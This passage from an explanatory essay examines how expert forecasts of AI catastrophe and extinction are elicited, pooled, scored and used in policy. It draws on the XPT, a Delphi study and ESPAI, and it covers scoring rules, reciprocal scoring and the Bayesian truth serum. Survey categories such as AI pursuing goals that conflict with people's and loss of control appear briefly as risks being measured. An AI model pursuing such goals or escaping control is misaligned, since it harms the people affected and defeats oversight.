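| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI concentrating power in a few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
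| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads developers to cut corners | 16.6% | 7% |

The XPT's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, about 60 times lower than the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. But the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe was around 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophic harm was 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

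We can roughly estimate how much the difference in death thresholds matters from Lewis Fry Richardson's research on wars. He found that wars a hundred times deadlier are roughly a tenth as common. If AI disasters followed the same pattern, one that kills at least a million people would be about 28 times as likely as one that kills at least 800 million, since the square root of 800 is about 28. The Delphi figures are also means, while the XPT's are medians, and in ESPAI the mean was about three times the median. Together these differences could account for the whole gap, so the two panels needn't disagree. This is only a rough check, because nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow Richardson's pattern.

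The dollar threshold is even easier to reach. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person alive. US agencies often value preventing one death at around $10 million, which would make $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the definition's death threshold. The losses may not have to come from a single catastrophic event. One expert, explaining a rating for discrimination by AI, thought the damage would be hard to keep under $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over five years.

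Deaths and financial losses were two of ten kinds of harm. The others included privacy, democracy and human rights, where the catastrophic level meant outcomes such as a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy. Including more kinds of harm raises the chance that at least one reaches the catastrophic level. If each of the ten had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 18%. The organisers acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, since a permanent dictatorship might be as bad as 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

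The response scale probably raised the numbers too. An equal split across its five levels puts 20% on each, close to the highest figures in the table. But experts didn't simply spread their points evenly, which would give a mean severity of 3 out of 5. The mean for dangerous capabilities was 3.49. In a comment on discrimination, one expert put 70% on the middle level, 30% on the level above, and nothing on catastrophe.

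A partial pull towards equal shares is more plausible, and it would matter most for the lowest figures. Even with safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including the risk that AI works less well for some groups of people than for others. Suppose respondents put a weight of 0.24 on the equal share, as in the earlier illustration with ESPAI's questions. A risk they thought had no chance of catastrophe would then get 0.24 × 20% = 4.8%. To test whether this explains the 5% floor, the organisers could ask a random half of a new panel a single yes-or-no question about catastrophe, and give the other half seven levels instead of five, adding two below catastrophic.

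So the threshold seems to explain most of why the top figures are so high, and the scale may explain much of why even the lowest are high. The Delphi procedure couldn't correct either problem, because all the experts used the same definitions in every round. Anonymity protects experts from peer pressure, but the histograms would still have passed on any bias those definitions caused.

The probabilities for the 18 risks also can't be added up, because the risks overlap heavily. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon counts under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers is mainly a cause of the other risks. The organisers warn against adding the probabilities, and they didn't ask for an overall one.

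### Four ways to combine five answers

When the discussion is over, somebody usually wants one number. Suppose five experts give extinction a probability of 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

The mean is 13.2%, and the median is 5%. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, which gives 5.3%. For the geometric mean of odds, each probability p first becomes odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). For n people, the formula is then

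pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Here the odds are about 0.0001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. Their product is 5.9 × 10⁻⁹, and its fifth root is 0.0226, which is a probability of about 2.2%. The mean of the same five answers is six times as high.

Changing a single answer shows what each method responds to:

| Method | Original answers | If 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | If 50% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
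| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 23.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.2% | 0.9% | 5.4% |

The mean is the right number for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be the one with the correct probability. But it depends mostly on the high answers. The expert who said 50% accounts for three quarters of the 13.2%, which is a serious problem if they meant "I don't know".

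The median is the middle expert's answer. It is hard to distort, because moving an answer further above or below it doesn't change it. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried experts are. If the two highest answers were 6% and 7% instead of 10% and 50%, the median would still be 5%.

Trimming protects against typing errors and joke answers, but for a tail outcome it may also remove the people who know something the others don't. If a tenth of respondents sincerely answer 80% or more, dropping the top tenth of answers removes part of the real disagreement.

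The geometric mean of odds finds the middle in terms of multiples, so an answer of 0.01% lowers the result about as much as an answer of 50% raises it. Another advantage is that if new evidence triples every expert's odds, the pooled odds triple too, which isn't true of the ordinary mean. Tripling the odds of the original mean, 13.2%, gives 31%, but if all five experts triple their odds, the mean of their new answers is only 23%.

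This makes the geometric mean of odds a reasonable way to combine the answers of people who interpret the same evidence differently. It doesn't suit Bates's case, in which one person is unsure which of several worlds is real. Its weakness for extinction questions is that it relies on very small answers being meaningful. Changing an answer from 0.01% to 0.0001% more than halves the result, yet people's answers about extinction can change by far more than a factor of 100 when the response scale changes.

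The method fails if anyone answers exactly 0%. The odds for that answer are zero, so the product is zero, and the pooled probability is zero even if everyone else says 90%. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, which makes the pooled probability 100%. Analysts often replace zeros with a small number, but the result depends on which number they choose. If a tenth of respondents write 0, replacing it with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% cuts the pooled odds in half. It is better to ask those people a follow-up question, such as whether they mean less than 1 in 1,000 or less than 1 in a million, and to publish how many still answered zero.

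No method of combining answers has clearly done best in tests against real events. Hanea and colleagues compared many methods on three sets of forecasts, about whether scientific findings would replicate and about world events. Some of the methods gave more weight to experts who offered better reasons or were more willing to change their minds. Most methods performed similarly, and most did somewhat better than the plain mean or median. In the XPT, the median forecast on short-run questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These results are good evidence for combining answers, but weak evidence about which method to use when the answers range from 0.01% to 50%.

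When experts split into two camps, no formula for combining their answers can resolve the disagreement. Combining the 20% and 0.12% from the adversarial collaboration gives 10% with the mean and 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds, but perhaps nobody in either camp believes either number.

### How headlines use these numbers, and what to publish

A median can be presented as the share of experts who hold a view. In 2023 the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, told audiences that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The claim came from ESPAI's 2022 question about loss of control, which covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment. The median of the 162 answers was 10%, so it is correct to say that half of the respondents gave at least 10%. But the Center attributed the result to AI researchers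 in general and left out permanent disempowerment.

Means cause a different confusion. A panel's mean is 10% if one expert in five says 50% and the rest say zero, but a summary of means such as "Experts judged 18 of 24 risks as having at least a 10% chance" sounds as if most of the experts thought so.

Researchers sometimes shorten results as journalists do. The introduction to the 2026 Delphi study reports that forecasters in the XPT gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

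The best protection is to publish every answer, with names removed. Readers can then use whichever average suits their purpose and check for clusters at 0%, 50% or an equal share. A chart of the answers should have a logarithmic scale, with a separate bar for zeros. For a short summary, the proportion of experts in each range works better than any average. Of the five experts in the example, one answered below 0.1%, two answered between 1% and 5%, and two answered 10% or more.

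If the experts discussed the question, the elicitor should publish their answers from both before and after, to show how the discussion changed them. The earlier set should include answers from experts who later dropped out.

The exact question wording and response scale should appear beside the number, along with any definitions, examples or categories that respondents saw. Even people who know a study well can mix up its questions. In his 2024 interview, Karger recalled the XPT's figures for extinction caused by AI as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those were its figures for extinction from any cause.

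## Checking answers that events may never settle

An elicitor can check an ordinary forecast by waiting for the outcome and applying a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. Waiting reveals almost nothing about a forecast of extinction, so researchers have looked for other tests. Some reward people for predicting each other's answers, and others check one person's answers for contradictions.

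### What a scoring rule reveals about small probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Two proper rules are in common use. For a forecast p of a yes-or-no event, the penalties are:

Brier penalty = (1 − p)² if the event happens, p² if it doesn't

logarithmic penalty = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

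The Good Judgment Project's scores, quoted earlier, double this Brier penalty. To see why the Brier rule is proper, suppose you believe the probability is q and report p. Your expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

You can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only if you report q. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) notes that honesty is also the best strategy under the logarithmic rule for people who maximise their expected payoff.

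The same formula shows why the Brier rule gives experts little incentive to report very small probabilities accurately. Someone who believes an event has a 50% chance but reports 60% adds 0.01 to their expected penalty, or $10 if each point costs $1,000. Someone who believes 0.1% but reports 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, yet adds only 0.00008, or 8 cents.

| Rule and outcome | Penalty for 0.1% | Penalty for 1% | Better forecast, and by how much |
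|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, nothing happens | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.1%, by 0.0001 |
| Brier, the event happens | 0.998 | 0.980 | 1%, by 0.018 |
| Logarithmic, nothing happens | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.1%, by 0.009 |
| Logarithmic, the event happens | 6.91 | 4.61 | 1%, by 2.30 |

If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better, but moving from 50% to 50.01% on some other question could erase that advantage. Under the updating rule in the first section, the logarithmic differences also show how far the outcome should change our trust in the two forecasters. The odds shift tenfold towards the one who said 1% if the event happens, and by a factor of 99.9 ÷ 99, or about 1.009, towards the other if it doesn't. Someone who trusted both equally, and then saw humanity reach 2100, should give the forecaster who said 0.1% a 50.2% chance of having been right.

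In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who overestimates tail risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know every event's true probability, but one never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, showing that this forecaster is worse takes on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion with the Brier scoring rule.

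Those numbers are so large because only one question in a hundred is about an event with a probability below 1%, and because the forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough under either rule. An elicitor could write a thousand questions about accidents and bankruptcies, and so detect overestimates of ordinary tail risks. The objection still holds for extinction, where there is only one question and it can't be repeated.

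The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it because it distinguishes small probabilities better and punishes false certainty. The rule rewards unsure forecasters for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible, as Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote, although they worry that it pushes these forecasters towards the top of their range. For example, someone who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report about 0.5%, which is far above the lower value but is also the right probability to use for a bet.

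Some people would penalize forecasters more for underestimating the risk of extinction than for overestimating it, on the grounds that underestimating is the worse mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock oppose this because forecasters would then report higher probabilities than they believe, and nobody could tell how much higher. They would rather collect honest forecasts and let policymakers decide how many false alarms are worth accepting.

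### Why no payment can reward a correct extinction forecast

A bonus for accuracy encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster can collect it whichever outcome occurs. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and pays for accuracy after the quarter ends. The respondent gets paid only if the firm survives, so their best answer is zero whatever they believe.

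A forecaster who believes extinction has probability q and reports p has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The first term drops out because nobody would be left to penalize after extinction, and the second is smallest when p is zero. A bonus for accurate extinction forecasts therefore rewards everyone for answering 0%.

Paying experts according to the accuracy of their answers fails for extinction because whether anyone gets paid depends on the outcome itself. A low chance of being checked is not enough to cause this failure. If an elicitor asked whether ten scientific findings will replicate, and announced that a laboratory would test one at random, honest answers would still earn the most on average.

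A sceptic could instead pay a worried forecaster $100 now, to be repaid with a bonus in 2100 if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% should agree to repay up to $100.10, and one who puts it at 1% should agree to up to $101.01. Over seven decades, inflation, interest and the chance that one of them dies would matter far more than this 91-cent difference.

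### Reciprocal scoring

Researchers have tried scoring forecasts against other people's answers, which are available immediately. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting skilled forecasters into two teams and paying each person according to how close they come to the other team's median. If you think the other team is skilled and is honestly looking for the answer, your best guess about its median is your best guess about the truth. The XPT rewarded forecasts of events after 2030 in a similar way.

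In a June 2021 experiment, 1,284 people answered ten questions about the coming weeks, such as oil prices and Covid cases. A random third could win $100 for being close to the truth, and another third for being close to the answers of 17 superforecasters. The rest entered a lottery. On the main measure, people predicting the superforecasters were as accurate as people predicting the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of answers, predicting the superforecasters worked slightly less well.

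Lehmann points out that these people were predicting the answers of a panel of proven forecasters, which differs from two similar teams predicting each other. They had unusually good reason to treat the panel's answers as a stand-in for the truth. The questions also weren't about tail outcomes. Lehmann also reviews a more relevant 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues. In it, scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy on low-probability events about as much as Brier scoring did.

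A second study by Karger and colleagues shows how peers can agree on a wrong answer. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US Covid deaths, with and without 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly (correlation 0.83). But their combined median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, when about 379,000 people actually died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months. Other projections that autumn were similar for 2020, so a different scoring rule might not have helped. Still, a rule based on the outcome would have penalised the error, whereas reciprocal scoring rewarded forecasters for sharing it.

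Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict their peers' answers. The peers' answers are a good proxy for the truth if their errors are independent, but a poor one if the peers have all read the same papers.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage honesty when forecasters know that they disagree. In the model by Karger and colleagues, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, so they report a weighted average of their own belief and the answer they expect from others. This does no harm in the model, because each forecaster expects the others to agree with them. But a forecaster who believes extinction has a 5% chance and expects the other team's median to be 0.4% would report 2.7% if they weighted the two equally, and 0.4% if they cared only about the prize. After the Covid tournament, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported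 something other than their true belief, by about 15% on average.

The same problem affects private information. Karger and colleagues imagine someone who finds an important article in an uncommon language. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But one person finding the article doesn't change the team's median. That person would have to persuade a large part of the team, and in the XPT few people persuaded anyone.

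Teams could also win by agreeing on a lazy answer such as zero. Karger and colleagues argue that this won't happen if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will work hard, and believes that hard work leads everyone to the same answer. But forecasters in the XPT still disagreed about AI after four months of work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the XPT's published medians are now obvious numbers to copy. Future estimates could converge on them without anyone having learned anything about AI.

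### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. It asks people for their own answer and for the share of respondents they expect to choose each answer. They earn points for predicting the shares well, and their own answer earns

ln(share who chose it ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 experts say whether extinction by 2100 has at least a 1% chance. If 40 say yes, and the average prediction was 25%, a yes earns ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47. If the average prediction for no was 75%, a no earns ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22.

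The scoring method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People whose honest answer is yes tend to expect more yes answers than other people do, so they expect yes to be more common than the average prediction.

This argument assumes that respondents started from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, which does not describe the camps in the XPT well. The most worried participants there also overestimated how worried others would be. If such errors pushed the average prediction of how many people would give high-risk answers above the actual share, those answers would lose points whether or not they were correct. The original Bayesian truth serum also requires a large group and answers in categories, so an elicitor would have to divide the probabilities into ranges, and the choice of ranges can affect the answers.

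Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and doesn't yet recommend using them, because the evidence is sparse and weak. In most tests of the serum, researchers didn't explain it to respondents and told them only that honest answers would earn the most. That claim affects answers: in one experiment, people who actually gave away some of their earnings gave 44%, while people who only said what they would give said 77% without the claim and 47% with it. In another experiment, people who saw their scores but didn't hear the claim gradually stopped saying they recognised made-up names, so the formula itself may help.

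A simpler scheme backfired in one experiment. It paid people according to how their reports compared with other people's, and they soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. People paid a flat fee were more truthful.

Even a serum that made everyone answer honestly would solve only part of the problem. In the donation experiment, people knew roughly what they would give and were tempted to exaggerate. Some AI researchers may exaggerate too, but the greater difficulty is that they don't know the probability of extinction, so even their honest estimates may be inaccurate.

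### Short-run indicators

Elicitors can also score forecasts of early signs of the long-run outcome, such as the events in the conditional trees described earlier. *Improving judgments of existential risk* suggests choosing signs by an evidence ratio. For an outcome X and a possible sign A,

evidence ratio = |mean estimate of X if A − mean estimate of X if not A| ÷ average standard deviation of the estimates

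If forecasters would on average put the chance of extinction at 6% after a certain AI accident and 1% without it, the difference is 5 points. If the standard deviations of those forecasts are 8 points and 2 points, their average is also 5, so the ratio of the difference to the average standard deviation is 1. The ratio would be near zero for the result of a baseball championship. A high ratio means forecasters agree that the event matters, but they may all be wrong.

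Suppose someone gives that accident a 20% chance of happening by 2030. They put the chance of extinction at 2%, and say they would raise it to 6% if the accident happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't. In 2030 the elicitor can score the 20%, along with the person's other short-run forecasts. *The forecasting proficiency test* reports that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and that scoring people against each other might identify the accurate ones sooner.

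In 2030, the elicitor can also ask for a new estimate of the probability of extinction. If the accident has happened and the person still says 2%, they should be able to name other news that offset it. Otherwise, they never believed in the connection as strongly as they said.

Short-run indicators measure forecasting skill and whether people update as they promised, but they can't show that 6% was the right estimate. They also haven't yet shown which camp to believe, since short-run accuracy in the XPT didn't correlate with long-run estimates of risk.

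### Checks an elicitor can run at once

Contradictory answers can't all be right, and researchers can look for contradictions without knowing the outcome or consulting a second panel. These checks all examine the experts' numbers except the last, which examines their reasons.

- Ask about an event and about a broader event that includes it, such as extinction by 2050 and extinction by 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk* gives the example of a person who thinks war in the next three years is less likely than war in one of those years.
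- Ask for the complement. The chance that fewer than 5,000 people are alive in 2100 and the chance that at least 5,000 are should add up to 100%. Put the questions far apart, or give each to a random half of the panel, because people who see both together will just subtract.
- Repeat the question a few weeks later, without showing people their earlier answer. If many answers change tenfold and nobody can say why, a single person's number means little, even if the group's median is stable.
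- Ask again on a second response scale, such as chances in a million. People who wrote 5% should now write something near 50,000.
- Ask for written reasons, then have readers guess the number from the reasons alone. If they can't tell the case for 0.1% from the case for 5%, the reasons don't support either number. This check also catches people who answered a different question, for example by writing about unemployment.

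The elicitor should publish how many people failed each check and keep their original answers in the data. Quietly deleting those answers could shift the result if worried and unworried people fail at different rates.

Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. Someone who thoughtlessly gives extinction 0% and survival 100% every time passes all the numerical checks.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

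Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in July 2024 that governments shouldn't use these probabilities. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving the number from a theory, or by showing a record of accurate forecasts. They argue that nobody can do any of these for extinction from AI. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would want evidence before acting on it.

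They also make a political argument. A democratic government has to justify its restrictions to those they burden, such as companies that would have to stop releasing their models openly, and a number that nobody can explain is not a justification. They don't object to such forecasts as research or for private decisions, and they think forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects can inform policy because those can be checked.

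titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* considers extrapolating from the deaths AI has already caused. There are too few such deaths to show a reliable trend, and any estimate would describe today's systems instead of the future ones that people fear. Forecasting records also leave the disagreement open. The XPT's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-run questions, but their probabilities of extinction differed eightfold.

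Katja Grace replied to this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025, arguing that policy already depends on guesses. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is betting on the size of the benefits and harms, even if it never writes down a probability. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. That is true of many short-run questions, but the Covid teams show that members of a well-informed group can all make the same mistake. Nobody has been able to test the claim on extinction.

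The evidence more clearly supports Grace's claim that the surveys refute the belief that nobody working in AI is worried. How many researchers are worried is a fact about people, and counting them requires no theory of extinction. Her claim therefore holds even if policymakers should, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' numbers. Grace makes only modest claims for the exact figures, which she calls rough estimates, and would often rather they led to urgent analysis than to action on the numbers themselves.

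A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. They place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, which is defensible but isn't evidence that the risk is small.

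They also cite Lina Khan, who considered herself an optimist at 15%, as proof that people interpret the same number in very different ways. The example can also support using numbers, because if she had only said she was optimistic, people would not have noticed how much her optimism differed from theirs.

How much the dispute matters depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose a safety programme costs the United States $10 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. At $10 million per life, the country's 340 million lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the programme is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 34,000. The XPT's medians of 0.38% and 3% are both far above that threshold, while the 1 in 30 million that college graduates gave when asked for odds is far below it.

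A policy that had the same effect but cost $10 trillion would be justified only if the risk were at least about 2.9%. The experts' median estimate is just above that threshold, and the superforecasters' is far below it. So Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against drastic measures, where the conclusion depends on which panel a government relies on. To justify cheap measures, a government only has to reject the very lowest estimates. In both cases, the assumption that the policy would cut the risk by a tenth is also a guess, and it matters as much as the probability.

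### Ranges, rankings and changes over time

The simplest alternative to using a single number or ignoring the panel is to report a range. The middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave extinction a probability between 0.25% and 12%, and a policymaker can check whether they would make the same decision at both ends. The range only describes how much the panel disagrees, though, and the true risk may lie outside it.

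Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, would keep asking for a probability but add two questions, about how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. The rest is ignorance, like the unseen faces of the die in the first section. Lohn calculates the probability as the evidence for, divided by the evidence for and against together:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
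|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

These two people agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is for safety, so their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. That is about the same as the gap between the camps in the adversarial collaboration. Knowing the source of the disagreement would be useful, because people could then look for evidence of safety instead of arguing about ways the world might end.

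The arithmetic is less convincing than the questions. Someone with 0.1% evidence for a catastrophe, none against and 99.9% ignorance would get a probability of 100%. Combining experts' answers is also delicate. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, their combined certainty is 32% if the rest is ignorance, but only 3% or 4% if the rest is certainty that there won't be one. Lohn accepts that different rules can give strange and varied results, and that giving these answers is also an attempt to quantify the unknowable.

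Respondents need less accuracy to rank items than to estimate totals, because an error that affects every item equally doesn't change the order. The Covid tournament is a partial test of this. The forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people as the second least effective policy, and a later study of 114 areas in Europe also found that limits on large gatherings did little. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the ranking and the studies differ partly because the tournament's order was stricter than most real ones. A ranking can be right despite a large error in the totals, as this one partly was, but forecasters can also agree on a wrong ranking.

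Changes over time have a similar advantage. If a question's wording triples everyone's answer, a rise from 3% to 6% still means their estimates have doubled. This works only if the wording, the scale and the mix of respondents stay the same, which favours a standing panel like LEAP over a new sample each year. Even then, the elicitor should track at least two questions about the same danger. Between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 surveys, answers to one question suggested that researchers had become much less worried, while answers to another barely changed.
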